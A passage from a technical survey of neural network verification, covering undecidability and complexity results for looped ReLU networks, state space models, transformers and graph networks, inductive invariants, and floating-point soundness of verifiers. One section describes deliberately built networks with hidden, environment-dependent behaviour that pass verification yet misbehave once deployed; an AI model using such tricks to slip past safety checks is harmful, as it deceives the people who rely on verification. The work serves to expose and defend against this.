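For z between 0 and 4, e(z) is zero exactly when z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, which means the first digit can be read as 1 or 3. For x = 0.6, e(z) is 0.4. The network replaces the fourth coordinate with the larger of its old value and e(z), so once this flag is positive, it stays positive. A similar check covers the digits for the machine's state.

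The target region requires an accepting state and a flag of 0. If a run reaches this region, every digit that the machine read was valid. Replacing the unread digits with valid ones does not change the run, so the machine accepts some real tape.

An approximate simulation would not be enough. Removing a bit multiplies the number by 4, so an error of ε can grow to 4ᵏε after k steps. A network that keeps this error small would have to grow with the number of steps, but one fixed network has to work for any number of steps.

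### What a step limit costs

Suppose the query asks whether the network reaches the target within T steps. The difficulty depends on how T is written. In unary, a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols, and in binary it takes ten digits. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves the following for ReLU networks of width 4, even if the start and target regions are boxes:

- **T in unary: NP-complete.** The formula with T copies of the network is only polynomially longer than the input, so this is as hard as an ordinary ReLU query.
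- **T in binary: NEXP-complete.** NEXP is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. Here, the certificate is a start state whose digits can hold an exponentially long tape.
- **No limit: undecidable.** A single start state is enough, since the question can be whether a given machine halts on an empty tape.

NEXP is known to be larger than NP, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm when the limit is written in binary, whether or not P equals NP.

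A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Applying the construction to such a machine gives a single network of width 4. No algorithm, even one designed for this network, can decide for every start state whether the network ever reaches the target.

Estimating the worst output over all permitted runs is still hard, even with an allowed error of just under ¼. The problem is NP-hard when the limit is written in unary, NEXP-hard when it is written in binary, and undecidable when there is no limit. With a unary limit and a tolerance, hardness also extends to smooth activation functions at width 6, as described earlier. It is not known whether NEXP-hardness extends to them with a binary limit.

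These results rely on networks that stretch distances by a factor of 4 when they read a bit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* conjectures that reachability is easier if the network never increases the distance between two states, because such a network cannot bring later digits of a number to the front.

### State space models

Language models also have no natural limit on the length of their input. The emptiness question is whether a model accepts at least one text, and answering it would require a separate formula for each length.

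A state space model reads a text token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. It updates its hidden state h by a linear rule, h′ = A·h + v. The vector v depends on the token, and in some models A does too. A ReLU network then computes the output from h. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that emptiness is undecidable. In their proof, the text describes a run of a counter machine, and each token gives an instruction and the machine's next state. The linear rule tracks the counters by adding or subtracting 1, and the rest of the model checks that every step is allowed, so the model accepts exactly the transcripts of runs that halt.

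The problem remains undecidable when the number of bits per value may grow with the logarithm of the text's length. If the length is limited, the problem is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary. When the limit is written in binary, the problem is in NEXP, and it is PSPACE-hard for models whose matrix A is diagonal and may depend on the token.

Emptiness is decidable for texts of any length if the number of bits per value is fixed. The hidden state then has finitely many possible values, so if the model accepts some text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. For the models with diagonal A, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

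### Transformers

Each attention layer in a transformer scores pairs of tokens, turns the scores into weights with softmax and gives each token a weighted average of the others' values, which a small ReLU network then processes. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP take images of a fixed size, so one formula is enough for each query. For texts of any length, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that emptiness is undecidable with only two attention layers and no information about token order.

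Softmax does not cause the difficulty. If all scores are equal, attention computes a plain average, and two such averages can be multiplied. Suppose a text of m tokens contains A tokens of kind a and B tokens of kind b.

1. The first layer computes the share of each kind, so every token receives B/m.
2. The ReLU network keeps this value at the tokens of kind a and sets it to 0 everywhere else.
3. The second layer averages again. A of the m tokens have the value B/m, so the result is A·B/m².

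To encode the equation xy = 6, the transformer computes (1 − |A·B − 6|)/m². The constants come from a marker that appears once, at the end of the text. Since A·B is a whole number, the result is positive exactly when A·B = 6, so the transformer accepts "aabbb" but not "aabb". Any polynomial equation can be split into equations with one product each, and the final network can add up their errors. An algorithm that decides emptiness would therefore also decide Hilbert's tenth problem. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), the case of a single softmax layer is still open.

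Limiting the input length gives the same complexity as limiting a controller's steps. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) show in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that, for a class of transformers that do receive position information, emptiness with a length limit is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. With fixed-width arithmetic and no length limit, the problem is in NEXP if the position information is periodic, as it commonly is in practice.

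Masking, which lets a token use only earlier tokens, such as the most recent one of a certain kind, can make emptiness harder still to decide. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for masked transformers in which each token attends to exactly one other, so it needs exponential memory in the worst case. The result also holds with a fixed number of bits.

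The proof uses texts that contain a binary counter (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on), with a marker between successive values. At each marker, the transformer attends to the previous one and checks that the counter has gone up by 1. Extending this idea gives transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ tokens. For n = 6, that is about 18 billion billion tokens, so nobody would find such a text by testing.

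A chatbot also feeds its own output back as input, much like a controller. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can perform any computation if they generate intermediate tokens before answering and have information about relative positions. Questions about what such a model will eventually output are therefore undecidable in general if the number of generated tokens is unlimited.

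### Graph networks

A graph neural network assigns a vector to each node of a graph. In each layer, a node adds up its neighbours' vectors and updates its own, and some layers also add up the vectors of all nodes in the graph. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) gives the example of a network that detects bot accounts on a social network. One might require that it flag every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute, whatever the other accounts do and however many there are.

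Whether such properties are decidable depends on how a network adds up and which activation function it uses, as Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, show. Combining sums over neighbours with sums over the whole graph makes multiplication possible. Take a graph with three kinds of nodes, a, b and c, and require that

- every a-node has as many c-neighbours as there are b-nodes in the whole graph, and
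- every c-node has exactly one a-neighbour.

If there are A nodes of kind a and B of kind b, then A·B edges join a-nodes to c-nodes. Each c-node has exactly one of these edges, so there are A·B nodes of kind c. The graph can therefore express multiplication, which lets it encode any polynomial equation in whole numbers.

This requires edges that carry values in both directions. In a directed graph where nodes receive values only from the nodes they point to, a c-node cannot count the a-nodes that point to it. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states that for networks with both kinds of sum and truncated ReLU (ReLU capped at 1), the corresponding logic is undecidable on undirected graphs but NEXP-complete on directed ones.

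*Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) summarizes what is known about whether any graph contains a node that a given network accepts. The graphs in the first four rows are undirected, and each node has one of finitely many labels.

| Sums | Activation and numbers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Over neighbours | Truncated ReLU, exact | PSPACE-complete |
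| Over neighbours and over all nodes, in separate layers | Truncated ReLU, exact | Decidable |
| Over neighbours and over all nodes, in the same layer | Truncated ReLU, exact | Undecidable |
| Over neighbours | ReLU, exact | Undecidable |
| Over neighbours, directed graphs | Fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete |
| Over neighbours and over all nodes, directed graphs | Fixed number of bits | NEXP-complete |

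Separate layers help because truncated ReLU caps each sum at 1 before the network can compare the two. Ordinary ReLU has no such cap, so sums over neighbours are enough to make the problem undecidable.

Limiting the number of neighbours per node also restores decidability, even if the labels can be any rational numbers. Such limits are natural in chemistry, where a carbon atom has at most four neighbours. Sälzer proves that the problem is then NEXP-complete, even with at most three neighbours and truncated ReLU. The AI model GPT-6 Astra proposed the idea for the proof, which again stores tapes as numbers. A tree represents an exponentially long run of a Turing machine. The root stores the first and last tape, and each node's two children represent the two halves of that node's part of the run. Since every level halves the run, a tree of polynomial depth is enough, and the network can check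 all the nodes in polynomially many layers.

With a fixed number of bits, the complexity of verification depends mainly on whether the network sums over the whole graph. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves the NEXP result in the last row. It also shows that searching for a counterexample with a limited number of nodes is NP-complete. In the paper's experiments, networks with 8-bit numbers were almost as accurate as those with full precision, so fixing the number of bits is a realistic restriction.

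### Checking a fixed number of steps

The simplest response to undecidability is to check only a fixed number of steps. For a ReLU network with a linear plant, each extra step adds one copy of the network to the query. Twenty successive advisories from the ACAS Xu networks would involve 6,000 ReLU neurons, instead of 300 for a single advisory, not counting the aircraft's motion. Tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV combine methods for neural networks with methods for dynamical systems, and they compete on such problems.

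Some properties can be proved by checking a fixed number of steps. If Verisig proves that the simulated car reaches the top of the hill within 112 steps, later steps do not matter. But a proof that a controller is safe for 112 steps does not rule out a crash at step 113.

### Proving an invariant

An inductive invariant covers any number of steps. It is a condition I on the state that satisfies three requirements:

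∀x (Start(x) ⇒ I(x))

∀x (I(x) ⇒ I(F(x)))

∀x (I(x) ⇒ ¬Bad(x))

The first two requirements imply that I holds at the start and after every step, and the third then rules out bad states. The network appears only in the second requirement, and only once. If I has no quantifiers and everything is linear, the negations of the requirements are ordinary existential ReLU queries.

The program that loops between lines 0 and 1 has such an invariant. The bad state is ℓ = 2, but "ℓ is not 2" is not inductive, because the state ℓ = 1, d = 5 satisfies it and leads to ℓ = 2. The program never gets into that state, so the invariant should exclude it:

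(ℓ = 0 ∨ ℓ = 1) ∧ d = 0.

This holds at the start. The program goes from line 0 to line 1, then returns to line 0 because d = 0, and d never changes. A single-step query therefore proves a property that unrolling the loop could not prove, no matter how many steps were unrolled.

Finding the invariant is difficult. In the crosswind example, people supplied the bound on the car's projected position, and VerSAILLE takes its invariant from an existing safety proof. For a controller whose state should stay in a box, one can first try the box itself as the invariant. The second requirement is then an ordinary output-range query, but if the requirement fails, the counterexample may be a state that the system never reaches.

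No method can find a linear invariant for every safe loop, because some safe loops have none. If they all had one, an algorithm could list all linear formulas and check each one, while also searching for a violation step by step. One of the two searches would always succeed, and reachability would be decidable. The same argument applies to polynomial invariants, and to any other class of formulas for which an algorithm can check the three requirements.

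Automatic tools can still succeed on many practical examples. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers can compute by counting tokens. For instance, a C-RASP program can count opening and closing brackets to check whether they are balanced. Even whether such a program accepts at least one text is undecidable. Jiang and colleagues translate the programs into loops that update their counters at each token, then use the model checker Kind 2, which calls SMT solvers, to compare programs on texts of every length. For each benchmark, learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total. However, the proofs are about C-RASP programs, and existing translations into C-RASP cover only idealized transformers, not trained ones.

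## Exact real numbers and the network that actually runs

The formulas for ReLU networks describe functions on exact real numbers. The software in an aircraft or a phone computes a slightly different function, because it usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds after nearly every operation. A property proved for the exact function may therefore fail for the software. Most solvers use floating-point numbers too, so rounding can also make the proof wrong.

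### Sums that depend on their order

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, it can no longer represent odd whole numbers, and adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. This means that

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the same example for 64-bit numbers, with 2⁵³ in place of 2²⁴.

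Dividing the three numbers by 2²⁴ gives 1, 2⁻²⁴ and −1. Suppose the sum of these results is a classifier's score for label 2, and label 1 has the score 0. Over the reals, label 2 wins by about 0.00000006. A program that adds from left to right gets a tie and chooses label 1 because it has the lower number. A program that first adds 1 and −1 chooses label 2. Both programs use the same weights, but a proof that this input gets label 2 is correct only for the second.

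Programmers rarely choose the order themselves. Libraries split long sums among many processor cores, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between devices and even between runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways the PyTorch library can compute the same layer on ordinary processors and graphics cards, and found that the results usually differed.

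### Theoretical and practical soundness

Jia and Rinard also showed that such differences can invalidate a verifier's answers. They found pairs of very similar images that the PyTorch network labeled differently, even though the complete verifier MIPVerify had ruled out a change of label.

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two guarantees for verifiers. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that contain the output of the exact network, even if the verifier itself uses floating-point numbers. A practically sound one computes bounds that contain every output the deployed program can produce. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not guarantee practical soundness either, unless the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic.

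To test this, the paper uses adversarial networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the computing environment, such as the order of additions or the precision of the numbers. These networks behave well in the arithmetic that the verifier assumes, but not in a particular deployment. The tests covered several well-known verifiers, and all were vulnerable.

This proves that someone who supplies a network can deceive a verifier, but not that ordinary networks often fail in this way. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests both deliberately deceptive networks and ordinary ones. Its certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning label's lead over another label can change. If the lead at an image is more than L·ε, no image within distance ε can have a different label. The certifier has been formally proved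 correct and computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

Murray tested three normally trained image classifiers and found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the certified test images found none at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a classifier of small photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. On this evidence, rounding is a minor concern for developers who verify their own networks at ordinary distances, but a serious one for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it passed verification.

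### Certificates for the solver's answers

The solver's own rounding errors would matter even if the deployed network computed exactly. In the master's thesis *Falsifikation eines Verifizierers Neuronaler Netze am Beispiel Marabous*, Krause made Marabou give wrong answers by exploiting its use of floating-point numbers in an algorithm designed for real numbers. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also ignore rounding in the network and in their own calculations.

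When a proof-producing verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it supplies a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a small example with two neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − ¾),

whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. The claim is that h₁ + h₂ ≤ ½. The triangle relaxation gives h₁ ≤ x₁/4 and h₂ ≤ x₂/4. Adding these to ¼ times x₁ ≤ 1 and ¼ times x₂ ≤ 1 gives the claim. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 1, ¼ and ¼, and the checker only has to add fractions. There is no room for error here, since h₁ + h₂ is exactly ½ at (1, 1). A checker that rounded could accept a proof of a slightly stronger claim that is false.

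For larger networks, the certificate is a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Marabou produces. Each branching point records a split on a neuron, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers for one of the contradictory sums described earlier. Slightly inaccurate multipliers still work if the contradiction holds by some margin, so the solver can keep using fast floating-point arithmetic while the checker uses exact arithmetic. If rounding makes the multipliers too inaccurate, the check fails, but a correct checker never accepts a false proof.

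Checking one list is fast. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The problem is the number of lists, which grows with the number of splits, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Marabou also stores a list for every bound it derives from a ReLU, and many of these bounds are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues remove the unnecessary ones during the search, and tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries with 16 GB of memory and five hours per query.

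| | All derived bounds kept | Unnecessary bounds removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lists per proof | 302,000 | 53,000 |
| Average solving time | 266 seconds | 295 seconds |
| Average checking time | 66 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Queries solved | 123 | 148 |
| Queries that ran out of memory | 57 | 11 |

A variant that uses the whole proof to choose which bounds to remove increased solving time by 7% to 20% on five of six benchmarks. The baseline was a version of Marabou that already produces proofs, so these figures exclude the time that proof production itself adds.

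The checking times are for Marabou's built-in checker, which itself uses floating-point numbers, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) replaces it with an arbitrary-precision checker whose core is formally proved correct. An earlier version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), was slower than the built-in checker. With an exact check, the proof no longer depends on the solver's rounding, but it still applies to the exact network, not the deployed program.

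### A finite number format

One can instead model the program's own arithmetic. Five 32-bit inputs have at most 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations, so if the order of operations is fixed, an algorithm can run the program on each of them. This decides every property that can be checked on a single input and its output, even for networks with sigmoid or sine neurons. Questions about a controller in a loop become decidable too if the state of the controlled system also consists of 32-bit numbers, because every run must eventually repeat a state. But no computer could try 10⁴⁸ inputs, and the motion of a real aircraft is not restricted to 32-bit values.

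Finite formats also remove the structure that makes ReLU solvers fast. Many devices run quantised networks, which use integers or fixed-point numbers with perhaps 8 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, explain that rounding turns the sloping part of a ReLU into a staircase whose number of steps is exponential in the number of bits. Linear programming is of little use for such a function, so they encode the individual bits for an SMT solver. They made this approach up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools by settling some values in advance, using as few bits as possible for each variable and removing redundant calculations.

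They also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a bit-vector formula, which can apply "and", "or" and "not" to each bit of a number. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that whether quantisation makes verification harder depends on how the problem states the number format. Many readers had concluded from the PSPACE-hardness result that it does so in general.

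| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | – |
| Weights already stored in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, with the number of bits given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, with the numbers of bits given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

If the weights are already stored in the format, each input entry takes no more bits than a weight. A counterexample is then a short certificate, so the 2017 argument, which had a gap for real inputs, works here unchanged.

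In the last two rows, a short query can involve enormous numbers, because a width of one million bits takes only a few digits to write. The hardness proof uses such numbers as truth tables. To decide whether ∀u ∀v ∃e φ(u, v, e) holds for true-or-false variables, the proof writes u as 0011 and v as 0101, so that the four columns show all combinations of u and v. The solver chooses four bits for e, and bitwise operations evaluate φ in every column at once. The formula is true exactly when some choice gives 1111. With k "for all" variables, the table has 2ᵏ columns. Bitwise operations treat each column separately, so the proof needs the network's arithmetic to relate different columns.

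For linear specifications with a separate format, the NP proof assumes that one can round the weights in polynomial time. The assumption fails for a weight such as ⅓ if the rounded value must be written out, because that value has as many digits as the format allows. Neither this gap nor the PSPACE result affects fixed formats of 8 or 32 bits, for which verification is NP-complete, as it is over the reals.

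Having fewer possible values does not in itself make the search easier, as polynomial equations over the whole numbers show. Linear programming also becomes NP-hard when the variables must be integers. Practical results with exact models of floating-point programs are modest too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how general program verifiers did on 912 tasks that treat networks as software. In the basic setup, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none wrongly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC answered 371 correctly and 121 wrongly.

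### Margins, intervals and a fixed order

A simple way to allow for rounding is to prove a stricter property than the one needed. If an alarm must stay off, the specification can require y < 1 − m instead of y < 1. The query stays linear, and the proof carries over to the deployed program if its output never differs from the exact one by more than m. A solver's tolerance δ has the opposite effect, since it makes the query's conditions easier to satisfy. Someone has to prove that m is large enough. In the sum with 16,777,216, rounding changed the result by 1, so a margin of 0.5 would have been too small. The margin needed depends on the numbers inside the network, not just on its output.

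Murray computes such a margin for each image and requires

lead > L·ε + E + E′.

The lead here is the one the program computes. E bounds its rounding error at the original image, and E′ bounds the error at every image within distance ε. Both bounds hold for any order of addition, so the guarantee does too. The guarantee assumes standard rounding and does not cover hardware that uses arithmetic shortcuts, or sigmoid and tanh neurons. For the digit classifier, the share of certified test images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For the photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 32.95%. The method certified no images with 16-bit numbers.

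Interval arithmetic with outward rounding replaces each number with a range, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The range always contains the exact result, but it may not contain the program's result if the program adds in a different order. For (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1, the interval contains only 1, while a single-precision program that adds the 1 before subtracting returns 0. Following the program's order gives a range from 0 to 2, which contains both results. Outward rounding alone therefore guarantees theoretical soundness, but practical soundness also requires the intervals to follow the program's order.

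A verifier can add further error terms to cover every order, but these build up from layer to layer. Murray tested this with ERAN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with such terms. When it ignored rounding in the network, it proved 41.26% of the photographs both robust and correctly classified. With error terms for 32-bit numbers, the share fell to 3.00%, even though Murray had deliberately set these terms too low.

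Developers can also fix the order of operations and the rounding rules in the deployed program, which makes it a single well-defined function that a verifier can follow step by step. This guarantees nothing unless the verifier models that order, and it may slow the network by ruling out faster ways of dividing up the sums. The proof applies only to programs that use this order, so a new library or processor may require a new proof. Quantised networks that add integers avoid this problem, because integer sums are the same in any order as long as no intermediate result is too large for the format.
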